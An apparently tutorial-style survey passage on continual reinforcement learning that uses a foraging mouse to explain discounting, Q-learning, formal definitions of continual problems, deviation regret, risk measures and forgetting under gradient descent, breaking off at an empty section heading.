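# Continual reinforcement learning: stability, plasticity and reward design drawn from the brain

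## Reinforcement learning in brief: rewards, policies and values

Reinforcement learning is learning what to do from rewards. Nobody shows the learner the right answer. It tries an action, receives a number measuring how good or bad the result was, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings larger numbers. Psychologists began studying this kind of learning in animals in the late nineteenth century, and mathematicians and computer scientists later built algorithms that do something similar in machines. Continual reinforcement learning has no natural end, because the world keeps changing, at least from the learner's point of view, and no fixed behaviour stays best.

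### Agent, environment and reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, divides the problem into an agent, which learns and chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything else. For example, the agent could be a mouse that leaves its nest to find food, whose location sometimes changes. At each time step the mouse receives an observation (what it sees and smells), chooses an action (walk to the hedge, walk to the oak or stay in the nest), and one step later receives a reward and a new observation. The reward is a single number, such as 1 for a berry and 0 for an empty trip. The mouse's whole life is one long sequence of observations, actions and rewards.

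If the current observation contains everything about the past that matters for the future, theorists call it a state. Much of the mathematics assumes the agent always knows the state. A real mouse usually doesn't, because it can't tell from the nest whether another animal has already stripped the hedge.

Sutton and Barto draw the line between agent and environment around what the agent can change at will. The mouse's muscles are therefore part of the environment, and so is the machinery that computes the reward, even though that machinery is inside the mouse's head. They put the reward outside the agent's control because it defines the task. This convention allows the reward for a berry to depend on how hungry the mouse is without any change to the theory.

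A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, part of a policy might be "from the nest, go to the hedge nine times in ten and to the oak otherwise". The reward function assigns a number, the reward, at each step. The approach rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of these rewards. One can reject this hypothesis, but it has worked in a wide range of applications.

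It also gives whoever writes the reward function a lot of responsibility. The textbook advises rewarding the goal itself and leaving out hints about how to reach it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

### Adding up rewards that never stop

The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. The return is the total reward from a given moment onwards. In a game that ends, the return is a plain sum. The mouse's foraging has no final step, so the sum can be infinite for both a good policy and a mediocre one, and then it can't be used to compare them.

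The usual repair is discounting. A discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a berry that arrives on the tenth step counts 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, times as much as one that arrives on the first. A reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 10. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the agent gives more weight to distant rewards.

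The alternative is to drop discounting and measure a policy by its average reward per step over the long run, so a berry next month counts as much as a berry today. This measure is normally used with the assumption of ergodicity, which means that where the agent starts and what it does early on do not affect the long-run average. The assumption fails when early actions can have permanent effects, as they do for a mouse that can starve in its first week.

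The two measures can disagree. Suppose a round trip to the hedge takes two steps and ends with food worth 1, while a round trip to the oak takes five steps and ends with food worth 3. The averages are 0.5 and 0.6 per step, so the oak is better. Now let the mouse compare discounted returns from the nest:

| Policy | Average reward | Discounted return from the nest, γ = 0.8 | Discounted return from the nest, γ = 0.9 |
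|---|---|---|---|
| Always the hedge | 0.5 | 2.22 | 4.74 |
| Always the oak | 0.6 | 1.83 | 4.81 |

The hedge has the higher value if the designer sets γ to 0.8, and the oak does at 0.9, even though the food in each place stays the same.

Discounting ranks the policies correctly if each is scored by its average value over all the steps of the trip, instead of its value from the nest alone. At γ = 0.8, the hedge policy then scores 2.5 and the oak policy 3.0. But these scores are just the average rewards divided by 1 − γ, a relation that Sutton and Barto prove holds in general. The discount factor therefore has no effect on the ranking, and one might as well use average reward from the start. Sutton and Barto recommend doing so for endless tasks in which the agent can only approximate its values. Practice has changed more slowly. In their review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal,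 Riemer and colleagues (2020) still define the return with a discount factor below one.

### Values and the Q-learning update

Reward measures how good a single step was for the mouse, while value is the total return it can expect from that point on. The path to the oak gives no reward for four steps, but it has a high value because of where it leads. An agent that chose by immediate reward would never take this path, so most algorithms choose by value, and most of their work goes into estimating it. This is the hard part because the agent receives rewards directly from the environment but has to work out values from experience.

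Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest ways of doing this. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s,a), for each action a in each situation s. The entry is its current estimate of the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward that just arrived, s' is the new situation, and max Q(s',a') is the highest entry in the table for that situation. The return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, so the old estimate should match r + γ max Q(s',a'). Any gap between them is the reward prediction error, and the update closes a fraction α (alpha, the step size) of it.

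Say the mouse is beside the hedge and its table gives "search here" a value of 0.5. It searches and finds a berry, so r = 1. The best value in its new situation is 0.4, and γ = 0.9. The reward and the discounted next value add up to 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.36. The prediction error is 1.36 − 0.5 = 0.86. With α = 0.1, the new value is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.86 = 0.586.

If the food has gone by the next visit, the reward is 0, the error is 0.36 − 0.586 = −0.226, and the value drops to about 0.563. The error is positive when things turn out better than estimated and negative when they turn out worse, a pattern that neuroscientists have also found in the firing of dopamine neurons. In the average-reward version, the agent drops the discount factor and subtracts its running estimate of average reward from r, so a berry contributes positively to the error only to the extent that its reward exceeds that average.

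Q-learning has the same problem with the hedge and the oak. It compares actions separately in each situation using discounted values, so at γ = 0.8 it settles on the hedge. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues more generally that Q-learning does not maximise average reward and that the policy it finds depends on the discount factor. Schwartz proposed the first algorithm that aims to maximise average reward directly in 1993, but the 2019 paper acknowledges that many problems with such algorithms remain open.

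The mouse also needs a rule for choosing actions from the table. If it always takes the action with the highest value, a few unlucky early trips can make it avoid the best spot permanently. Sutton and Barto tested this rule on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten actions whose rewards were noisy. The agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value found the best one in only about a third of the problems. An agent that acted at random one step in ten usually found it, but could never choose it more than 91% of the time, because it kept making random choices even when they were no longer useful. Exploring means giving up some reward, and how much exploration is worthwhile depends on how likely the world is to have changed.

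### What a neural network adds

A table works when situations are few and recur exactly. A mouse never gets quite the same view of a hedge twice, and a robot's camera can produce more images than anyone could list. Most modern systems therefore replace the table with a neural network, which takes an observation as input and outputs estimated values. The network consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function. Learning changes the weights by gradient descent. For each weight, the algorithm works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Unlike the entries in a table, the weights are shared by all situations, so an update after finding berries in one hedge also changes the estimates for other hedges, and perhaps for the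 oak. This sharing lets the network make a sensible guess about a hedge the mouse has never visited, but it also means that learning one thing can damage another. A network typically has far fewer weights than there are situations, so, as Sutton and Barto point out, making the estimate for one situation more accurate invariably makes others less accurate.

### When the food moves

An environment is stationary if the same action in the same state always has the same chances of leading to each outcome and each reward. When such an environment has finitely many states and actions, at least one policy is as good as or better than every other in every state. It therefore makes sense to pursue the usual aim in reinforcement learning, which is to find such a policy, then stop learning and use it. Q-learning with a table is guaranteed to converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every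 action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

In a non-stationary environment the rules change over time. Khetarpal and colleagues allow nearly everything to change, including what actions lead to, what earns reward, how observations arise and which actions are available. They also describe a complementary view, in which the underlying rules never change but the agent can't see everything that affects what happens. If the berries vanish from the hedge because of the season or a rival mouse, a mouse that could observe these things would find nothing odd. The second view seems closer to how animals and people encounter change, but the first is easier to work with and more common in continual learning research.

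An agent that stops learning can do badly when the rewards move. Suppose a mouse's berries are in one of two hedges, equally far from its nest, and switch hedges every hundred trips. A mouse that learned "go left" and then stopped learning finds food on half its trips in the long run, the same as if it chose by coin toss. A mouse that changes sides after each empty trip misses about one trip in a hundred.

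The rule "change sides after an empty trip" is itself a fixed policy, provided the policy can take memory as an input. A formal definition of the continual problem therefore has to specify where acting on memory ends and learning begins. The practical point still holds for the mouse, because whoever wrote the rule would have had to know in advance that there are two hedges and that the berries alternate between them.

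An agent can keep learning and still adapt too slowly if its learning keeps slowing down. Suppose the mouse values a hedge by the average of all its trips there, which means using a step size of 1/n on the nth trip. This meets the conditions for convergence, but after a hundred full trips the average is 1, and it takes another hundred empty ones to bring it down to a half. With a constant step size of 0.1, seven empty trips are enough, because the weight of old trips decays exponentially. The estimate then never settles, and changes with every lucky or unlucky trip even when the hedge hasn't changed. Sutton and Barto consider this failure to settle desirable in a changing world. They add that effectively non-stationary problems are the most common kind in reinforcement learning, partly because the agent's policy changes as it learns, which changes the values it is estimating.

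An agent that returns to a familiar source of reward will notice if the reward is gone, but it may miss a better option that appears elsewhere. In one experiment in Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent learned a map of a maze and used it to plan the shortest route to a goal. After 3,000 steps, the experimenters opened a shorter path and left the old one in place. The agent never switched, because its map did not include the shortcut, and the more it planned, the less likely it was to wander to where the shortcut was. A second agent found the new path because its planning added a small reward for actions it had not tried recently, proportional to the square root of the time since the last try. Checking those actions takes extra steps, and Sutton and Barto doubt that any solution to this problem is both perfect and practical.

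The designers added that extra reward, which was not part of the maze itself, so that the agent would keep looking. They therefore kept the agent adaptable partly by changing what it was rewarded for. This raises two questions for any agent in a world like the mouse's: how can it keep learning for as long as the world keeps changing, when each new lesson alters the weights that hold the old ones, and what should it be rewarded for?

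## What makes a reinforcement learning problem continual

Continual reinforcement learning began with a doctoral thesis, *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments* (Ring, 1994), which defined continual learning as "the constant development of complex behaviors with no final end in mind". Ring mainly wanted agents to learn ever more complicated skills by building on the ones they had, so he designed an agent called CHILD that learned hierarchically. A mouse that has learned to cross a field, for example, could treat the crossing as a single step when it learns the way to a barn.

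That definition doesn't mention a changing world, but Ring's later work does. In *Toward a Formal Framework for Continual Learning*, Ring (2005) pointed out that most reinforcement learning research assumed a stationary world. Research on transfer, the reuse of earlier learning on a new problem, mostly dealt with supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right answers. He combined reinforcement learning and transfer in a framework for an agent that keeps getting better at earning reward in a complex, changing world.

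### What changes, and why

Khetarpal and colleagues list seven things they want from a continual learner. It should learn online, from each experience as it arrives. It should acquire skills while solving the tasks it is given, without needing to know which task it is on. It should learn incrementally, with no fixed training set, and be able to build on its skills later. It should keep the abilities it already has. When the world changes, it should adapt efficiently and recover quickly.

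The survey's seven abilities describe a good learner more than a problem. A mouse could have all of them and live in a wood where nothing changes. The survey also leaves some doubt about how much an agent must retain. Someone who learned tennis as a child and hasn't practised since may play badly as an adult, but it isn't clear that they have failed at continual learning.

Khetarpal and colleagues sort changes by scope, meaning which things change, such as the rewards or the available actions, and by driver, meaning what causes the change. Change is passive when it doesn't depend on what the agent does, as when berries go out of season, and active when it does, as when the mouse strips a hedge of its berries. Hybrid problems have both kinds, and stationary ones have neither. The driver affects what a good agent can do, since the mouse can only adapt to the seasons but can choose not to strip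 the hedge.

An agent can learn only if change in the environment is limited in some way. If rewards could change arbitrarily at every step, past experience would carry no information about the future. Researchers therefore usually assume that the environment either drifts at a bounded rate or stays fixed for stretches between sudden changes.

Khetarpal and colleagues show how to rewrite a problem with changing rewards and dynamics as one with fixed rules, which makes it hard to define a continual problem as one whose rules change. For example, if the reward r(s,a,t) depends on the state s, the action a and the time t, we can define a larger state ŝ = (s,t) and hide t from the agent. The reward r(ŝ,a) then follows a fixed rule, but the agent can't see the whole state.

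Including time in the state doesn't make the problem easier, because time never repeats, so the mouse never meets the same full state twice. But the same problem can be described as either changing or fixed, so we can't tell whether it is continual by asking whether it changes.

### Transfer, multi-task and meta-learning

Several neighbouring fields also study agents that face more than one task, and researchers have often used their names interchangeably. The usual set-ups differ in how the tasks arrive and in whether learning has an end:

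| Setting | What the agent meets | When learning ends |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | Source tasks, then a target task, with known boundaries between them | After training on the target task |
| Multi-task learning | A set of tasks, usually fixed and known | When the agent does well across the set |
| Meta-learning | Many tasks from an unchanging distribution, to practise learning, then new tasks from a similar one | After a short period of adaptation to each new task |
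| Continual learning | A stream of experience whose make-up changes, often without warning | Never |

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe multi-task learning as continual learning without the time dimension, and transfer learning as the part of continual learning that leaves out forgetting. They also require scalability, because an agent with unlimited resources could store all its data and train a separate model for each task. A common test in the work they review averages the agent's score over all the tasks so far in a finite sequence. A single policy that could recognise and handle every task might get a perfect score on such a test without further learning. Whether an agent needs to keep learning therefore depends both on the world and on whether the agent can represent such a policy.

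### A definition based on the best agents

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) build this dependence into their definition in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. Informally, a problem is continual if the best agents never stop learning. They make this exact by defining what it means to stop learning purely in terms of behaviour.

A history h is the sequence of actions and observations so far. An environment e is a function that takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next observation. An agent λ (lambda) is a function that takes a history and returns probabilities for the next action. This function covers the agent's whole lifetime, including the effects of any learning algorithm it runs, so a mouse that uses Q-learning and a mouse that always goes left are both agents. A reinforcement learning problem consists of an environment, a measure of performance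 such as average reward, and a set Λ of agents from which the designer can choose. The best agents are the members of Λ with the highest performance.

Next comes the agent basis, a set of agents that will count as fixed behaviours. For the mouse with two hedges, the basis could contain just "always left" and "always right". A learning rule σ (sigma) selects one member of the basis after each history. The basis generates an agent if some learning rule reproduces the agent's behaviour at every history that can occur:

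λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

The history appears twice because the learning rule uses it to select a member of the basis, and that member then uses it to choose an action. The basis of "always left" and "always right" generates the mouse that changes sides after each empty trip. The learning rule selects "always left" until a trip to the left is empty, then "always right" until a trip to the right is empty, and so on.

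An agent reaches the basis if, after some possible history, it behaves exactly like one member of the basis forever, whatever happens next. If a mouse would settle on the left hedge after a thousand full trips in a row, it reaches the basis as long as that streak is possible, however unlikely. A continual learning agent is one that the basis generates and that never reaches the basis. A problem is continual, relative to a basis that generates all the agents in Λ, if none of the best agents ever reaches that basis.

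Three woods illustrate the definition, with average reward as the measure and the same two-member basis:

- In the first wood, the food is always in the left hedge. "Always left" is a best agent, so the problem isn't continual.
- In the second, a coin toss decides which hedge will have food forever. Neither member of the basis is best, since each has only an even chance of finding any food. A best mouse tries one hedge, then stays with it if it has food and otherwise moves to the other for good. It learns and then stops, so this problem isn't continual either.
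- In the third, the food switches hedges every hundred trips, as in the earlier example. Every best mouse keeps switching too, so this problem is continual.

### The switching experiment

Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with an experiment in a small grid world. The environment contained 10 problems with the same positions and moves but different walls and rewards, and each problem had a unique best policy. The active problem changed with probability 0.001 at each step, so a problem lasted about a thousand steps on average. The agent could see its position but not which problem was active.

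Two Q-learning agents each took a random action 15% of the time. One kept its step size at 0.1, while the other gradually reduced its step size to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned a higher average reward. The basis was the set of all policies that choose actions using a fixed table of values, with the same 15% of random actions. The agent whose step size fell to zero ended up with one such table, which was bound to be wrong after a later switch.

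The authors call the result unsurprising. It shows that an agent that kept learning did better than one that stopped, but the definition is about the best agents, and neither of these was shown to be among them. The claim about the best agents rests on the argument that any fixed table stops being optimal when the problem switches, which depends on the tables having no memory. A policy with memory could use recent rewards to identify which of the 10 problems was active and act accordingly. That policy would be one fixed rule, and if the basis included it, the same grid world might no longer be continual.

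### Hard cases for the definition

A mouse that goes left on odd trips and right on even trips, whatever it finds, is a continual learning agent relative to the basis of "always left" and "always right", because it switches between the two forever. Few people would say that it is learning anything. The definition allows this because a learning rule can be any function of the history, including one that only counts trips. If the food also alternates on every trip, the problem is continual relative to the same basis, even though a mouse that knows the pattern has nothing left to learn.

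Conversely, an agent that never changes its behaviour can be a continual learner relative to some bases. Take a mouse that always goes left, and a basis with two timetables: "left on odd trips, right on even trips" and the reverse. Switching timetables on every trip reproduces the mouse's behaviour, and the mouse never follows either timetable for good, so it is a continual learner relative to this basis. Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases generate the agent without containing it. They say only that one can understand an agent *as if* it were searching through a basis, and they treat this apparent search as the behavioural sign of learning.

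Changing the basis can also change whether a problem is continual. According to Theorem 4.1 in their paper, no member of the basis is among the best agents in a continual problem, but another basis nearly always exists that generates the same agents and makes the problem non-continual. The only exception is when every available agent is either in the basis or among the best. In the third wood, one can add to the basis the policy "change hedges every hundred trips", starting on the correct side. Because this policy is a best agent and now belongs to the basis, not every best agent keeps searching, so the problem is no longer continual, even though the wood and the mouse's behaviour are the same as before.

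A model with frozen weights is a more practical test of the definition. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys models that adapt without changing their weights. Such a model acts on a context, a record that may include recent observations, actions and rewards, and its behavior changes as the context does. If the basis contains every possible setting of the model's weights, each able to read the context, the frozen model is a member of the basis and counts as having settled from the start. If the basis contains only memoryless rules that respond to the current observation, the frozen model may switch among them forever, in which case it counts as a continual learner. The definition can therefore classify the same model either way, depending on which of these two reasonable bases we use.

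Such a model may still fail to adapt well indefinitely. Run and Ding point out that old context can become misleading after a change and then useful again if earlier conditions return. A finite context also has to leave things out, and once evidence about last winter is dropped, the model must gather it again unless another memory has kept it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, accept that in-context adaptation can in principle be a continual learning rule, but they consider it an open question whether finite contexts are enough for exploration and for working out which past actions led to a reward.

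### Does the choice of basis make the definition empty?

Abel and colleagues raise the objection that if a change of basis can make a continual problem non-continual, the definition doesn't describe the problem itself. In reply, they conjecture that any definition of continual learning that uses ideas like "learning" and "convergence" will depend on some arbitrary reference object. They also argue that the choice of basis is much less arbitrary in practice. A designer picks a neural network whose size depends on the available memory and computing power, and each setting of its weights is a member of the basis. The learning rule must also be one a computer can run, such as gradient descent, so it can't jump straight to the ideal weights after every observation.

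The second reply is convincing for a network that has no memory and learns by changing its weights. It is weaker for the frozen model, because the hardware is the same under both bases and the designer still has to decide whether reading the context counts as fixed behaviour or learning. Resource limits rule out many bases but don't determine a unique one. It therefore seems best to treat "continual" as a relation between a world, a set of possible agents and a chosen line between acting and learning. Anyone who calls a problem continual should state where that line is. Even then, it may be hard to tell whether the problem is continual, since Abel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given agent reaches a given basis.

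Behdin and colleagues apply the definition to systems in commercial use, where one must also choose what counts as the agent. Many companies train a model, deploy it with fixed weights and retrain it when its performance drops. The deployed model alone has stopped learning, but an agent that includes the engineers and their retraining process may never stop. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a valid learning rule, but they prefer agents that decide for themselves when and how to update. They also note that an agent could count as settled if it stays sufficiently close to one policy, which would make sense where a range of performance is acceptable.

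Behdin and colleagues' main claim is that deployment is a continual problem whenever the agent can't reach an optimal policy but still receives rewards that it could learn from. This follows from Abel and colleagues' definition only with the further premise that the agent will keep having reasons to change. In the wood where a coin toss places the food permanently, neither fixed policy is optimal and the mouse receives rewards, but the best mouse still stops learning after one or two trips. Behdin and colleagues argue for the premise separately, pointing to changes that the agent's own actions cause, outside changes, new goals and situations that never came up in training.

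Their examples make the premise plausible. When the ride-hailing company Lyft matches a driver with a passenger, the trip moves the driver, which changes the matches available later. In 2021 Lyft deployed a system that kept learning from these outcomes, and it attributed more than $30 million a year in extra revenue to the system. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and can go from deployment to new training data in one and a half to two hours. Trained this way, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. These gains are substantial, but they don't show how much came from continuing to learn and how much from learning from real users at all. Separating the two would require training a system on the same kind of feedback, freezing it and measuring how quickly it fell behind.

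### Small agents in a large world

An agent may need to keep learning even if the world never changes, because it is too small to remember everything useful. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) make this limit part of the problem by defining the aim as maximising average reward over an endless future with limited computation per step. They leave the exact form of the limit open, because the bottleneck could be processing, memory or communication between processors, depending on the technology.

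One of their examples is an agent that predicts electricity prices in a world with two seasons. Prices follow a different pattern in each season, and the patterns never change. A large network can learn both patterns and then stop learning. Given the same prices, a small network with room for only one pattern has to keep learning, because it must relearn the right pattern whenever the season changes.

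In another example, an agent repeatedly chooses one of two biased coins to toss and wants heads. If the coins stay the same, it can eventually settle on the better one. But if each step carries a fixed chance that someone replaces a coin with a new one of unknown bias, the agent has to keep learning about new coins. This need comes from changes in the world, so a larger memory wouldn't remove it.

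Kumar and colleagues argue that average reward doesn't penalise an agent for forgetting a task that never returns or one that it can relearn quickly. This conflicts with tests that score an agent on every task it has seen. Long-run average reward also doesn't distinguish an agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps and then does well from one that does well from the beginning. Kumar and colleagues suspect that this flaw matters less for a limited agent in a changing world, where slow learning keeps reducing reward.

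They also use regret to distinguish ordinary from continual learning. Regret is how much worse an agent does than it would if it already knew some learning target, such as the biases of the coins. They score predictions by the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. An ideal predictor's average regret over T steps is then at most H/T, where H is the amount of information in the target. If H is 100 units, the average regret is at most 1 after 100 steps and at most 0.01 after 10,000. An agent whose regret vanishes in this way has effectively finished learning. In continual learning, regret typically persists because the target keeps changing or the agent can't hold all the information it needs.

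This approach needs a learning target instead of an agent basis, but Kumar and colleagues say that the agent and environment don't determine a unique target. Regret is zero from the start if the target contains no information, and may never vanish if it contains every future observation. This supports the conjecture by Abel and colleagues that some reference object is unavoidable. The limit on computation makes the choice of target less arbitrary, because a useful target must be one the agent could learn about in a reasonable time and act on with the computation it has.

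If a problem is continual only because the agent is too small, it would stop being continual for a big enough agent. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis, from 2024, implies that no agent will be big enough for real-world problems, because the world is far more complex than any agent in it can represent. Agents are also part of the world, and each animal or program that learns makes it more complicated for the others. The hypothesis is a claim about the real world and doesn't follow from the definitions. It is believable for a robot in a city, but not for checkers, which computers have solved.

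### Judging an agent that can't start over

Abel and colleagues need some measure of performance to identify the best agents. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual measures don't suit the continual case. They reject four habits of the field: assuming the agent can return to earlier states, aiming for a fixed product such as an optimal policy, judging agents by expected total reward, and testing them in games that restart. Each habit makes the others seem natural. A game that restarts, for example, has a fixed optimal policy to find and an average score to measure.

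They object to total and average reward because an agent's first choices may put it in a permanently easier or harder world. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors without knowing what is behind them. The left door leads to playing rock-paper-scissors forever against an opponent that always plays rock, and the right door leads to playing Go forever against a strong opponent. An agent that happens to go left will score higher than one that goes right and learns to win most of its games of Go, so the scores mostly reflect one uninformed choice.

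Elelimy and colleagues propose to judge agents by deviation regret instead. A deviation is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as replacing it with one particular fixed policy. At each moment of the agent's actual life, one compares two expected returns over the next H steps, one with the deviation and one without:

deviation regret = average over time of (return with the deviation − return without it)

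Both returns start from the agent's actual situation. If the average stays above zero, the agent would have done better by adopting the change. An agent adapts well relative to a set of deviations if its regret for every deviation in the set approaches zero in any environment. Elelimy and colleagues argue that meeting this standard requires continual learning if the set includes all the fixed policies available to the agent.

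They give an example with two places. Staying in the first gives a reward of 1 per step, staying in the second gives 2, and moving between them gives −10. The agent starts in the second place but moves to the first while exploring. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying in the first place is worth 2 in total discounted reward, while moving back is worth −10 + 0.5 × 4 = −8. The agent should therefore stay, and deviation regret at this point doesn't include the loss from the earlier move. With a discount factor above 11/12, moving back becomes the better choice. Sutton and Barto's argument that the discount factor has no effect on the ranking of policies doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the starting point doesn't affect the long run.

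One experiment removed the restarts from a standard simulation of a swimming robot and trained 10 agents for 50 million steps with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. All 10 learned for a while and then failed, and none was still learning by 20 million steps. Once the agents had failed, the best policy from earlier in each agent's own training nearly always earned more reward than its current one. The networks could therefore represent a better policy, and deviation regret detected the failure.

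The experiment shows that a common algorithm can fail when it has to run without restarts, an example of the loss of plasticity that many researchers now study. It doesn't show that swimming is a continual problem, because the better alternatives were saved policies, so an agent that had stopped learning at the right moment would have avoided the collapse.

Deviation regret also has limits. An agent can estimate it from its own experience if it always gives every action at least probability c. But the estimate multiplies one correction factor for each of the H steps the agent looks ahead, and the bound on the result grows like (1/c)ᴴ. With c = 0.1 and H = 20, this is 10²⁰, so estimates could be extremely noisy. More fundamentally, Elelimy and colleagues concede that deviation regret can't rank all agents, because different agents end up in different situations. The definition by Abel and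 colleagues needs a ranking because it depends on which agents are best, so deviation regret is more useful for checking whether an agent is adapting than for deciding whether its problem is continual.

Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticise the custom of tuning an agent's settings over its entire lifetime. In Atari games, for example, researchers may try each setting for 200 million frames and then report the best one's results over the same number of frames. This kind of tuning is impossible in a truly endless problem, because the agent has only one lifetime.

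### Adding risk

Average reward treats a steady stream of rewards and an erratic one as equal if their means are the same. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, want a continual agent to be able to account for risk, and they propose two requirements. The agent must be able to compute its risk assessment from a finite memory, and new observations must always be able to influence both that assessment and the agent's behaviour.

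Rojas and Lee argue that the usual risk measures fail. A static measure assesses the total outcome at some fixed time. If that time is infinitely far away, the agent would need infinite memory, and if it is finite, nothing that happens afterwards counts. A nested measure builds each day's risk from the next day's. Such measures must be consistent over time, which Rojas and Lee take to mean that new observations can't change which of two options is riskier. This second argument seems too strong. The standard consistency condition requires only that if one option will look less risky tomorrow whatever the agent observes, it must look less risky today. A mouse can still decide that a hedge is riskier than it thought when it smells a cat. The argument against static measures doesn't have this problem. Rojas and Lee propose an alternative, ergodic risk measures, which is meant to avoid both of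 the problems they describe.

The definition by Abel and colleagues already allows for risk, because their performance measure can be any bounded statistic of future rewards. Whether a problem is continual can depend on which measure is used. Suppose one hedge always has 1 berry, while 3 berries sit in one of two other hedges and have a 1% chance of switching between them before each trip. A mouse that follows the 3 berries, changing sides after each empty trip, averages 2.97 berries per trip, so if performance is average reward, the best mice keep following the berries forever. If performance is instead the average over the worst 1% of trips, following the berries scores 0 and the steady hedge scores 1, so a best mouse can go to the steady hedge forever and the problem is no longer continual.

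## What continual reinforcement learning shares with continual supervised learning

In continual supervised learning, the learner keeps receiving examples paired with correct answers, called labels, and the distribution of these examples shifts over time. Suppose that each morning a mouse guesses how many berries are on a hedge it can see from its nest, then counts them. The count is the label, and it changes with the season regardless of what the mouse guesses. This mouse has an easier problem than one that must choose where to forage, but both can forget what they learned last summer, for much the same reason.

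### Supervised learning as a special case

Khetarpal and colleagues turn reinforcement learning into supervised learning by adding four assumptions:

1. The policy is deterministic. A function f with weights θ (theta) takes an input x and outputs a prediction ŷ, which counts as the agent's action.
2. The state consists of the input x and the right label y*, but the agent sees only x when it acts.
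3. The reward is the negative of a differentiable loss, r = −ℓ(y*, ŷ). The loss measures how wrong the prediction is, for example by its squared error.
4. The agent's actions have no effect on which inputs and labels come next.

The third assumption helps the learner a lot. If the mouse guesses 3 and the hedge holds 5, the squared error is 4, and its slope at 3 shows that a higher guess would have been better. An ordinary reward would give only the number −4, without showing whether to guess higher or lower. The fourth assumption removes the need to explore or plan, since today's guess doesn't affect what happens tomorrow.

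Abel and colleagues fit supervised learning into their framework without a differentiable reward. Each observation contains a new input and the correct label for the previous one. The agent chooses one of k labels, and the reward is +1 for the correct label and −1 for any other. Their basis is the set of all fixed classifiers, which always give the same input the same label. The problem is continual if every best agent keeps switching between these classifiers forever.

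They list new kinds of input among the changes that might make the problem continual, but new inputs alone aren't enough with this basis. If every picture always has the same label, such as "hawk" for a picture of a hawk, one classifier gets them all right however the mix changes. For the problem to be continual, either the labels have to change or the basis has to shrink, for example to the classifiers that a small network can represent.

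### Why gradient descent forgets

The learner wants weights that do well over the rest of its life. If ℓ₀ is the loss on the present example, ℓ₁ the loss on the next one and so on, the objective to maximise is

J(θ) = −E[ℓ₀(θ) + ℓ₁(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)]

where E stands for the expected value. Gradient descent works on the example at hand, so it lowers ℓ₀ and leaves out every later term. This does no harm when the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. All the terms then have the same expected value, and a change that lowers one lowers them all. When the distribution shifts, the terms differ, and the updates favour the present. Khetarpal and colleagues, who give this derivation, put the failure down to the linearity of expectations, but the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations in both cases. What fails is the equality of the terms.

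Alternating between two tasks is enough to cause forgetting. Suppose the hedge always holds one berry in summer and none in winter. The mouse guesses the number of berries as b + c × winter, where "winter" is 1 in winter and 0 in summer. The weights b and c start at 0, and each season lasts long enough for gradient descent to bring that season's error to zero.

| At the end of | b | c | Guess for summer (truth: 1) | Guess for winter (truth: 0) |
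|---|---|---|---|---|
| First summer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First winter | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second summer | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second winter | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

In the first winter, the guess b + c has to fall from 1 to 0. A small change in b affects the error as much as the same change in c, so gradient descent lowers each by 0.5. The guess for summer drops to 0.5, although no summer example contradicted it.

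The values b = 1 and c = −1 would fit both seasons, so the forgetting isn't caused by a lack of capacity. If each winter update also included the summer loss, the first step would be the same, because that loss is flat at its minimum. From the second step on, the summer term would pull b back up while c kept falling. Even without the summer term, the forgetting in this example halves with each full cycle, so the mouse eventually learns both seasons. A learner that meets each task only once has no repeated cycles in which to do this.

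The formula is also limited because it scores one fixed setting of the weights over a whole lifetime, while a continual learner can change its weights. Suppose the mouse can't tell which season it is. Its best fixed guess is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 every day. If the seasons are long, a mouse that relearns the count each season has a lower average error, even though it completely forgets the other season.

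The same bias appears in reinforcement learning when an algorithm treats each episode, a stretch of experience with a definite end, as a fair sample of its future. It then maximises reward within the episode and ignores everything after it. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of an automated taxi that meets different traffic in the morning rush, at lunchtime and in the evening. If it updates its policy only to suit the morning rush, it can get worse at handling evening traffic. With an accurate forecast of how much of its future each period would fill, an agent could weight its updates accordingly. But future data don't exist yet, so remedies for forgetting need a substitute, such as stored examples from the past.

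### What reinforcement learning adds

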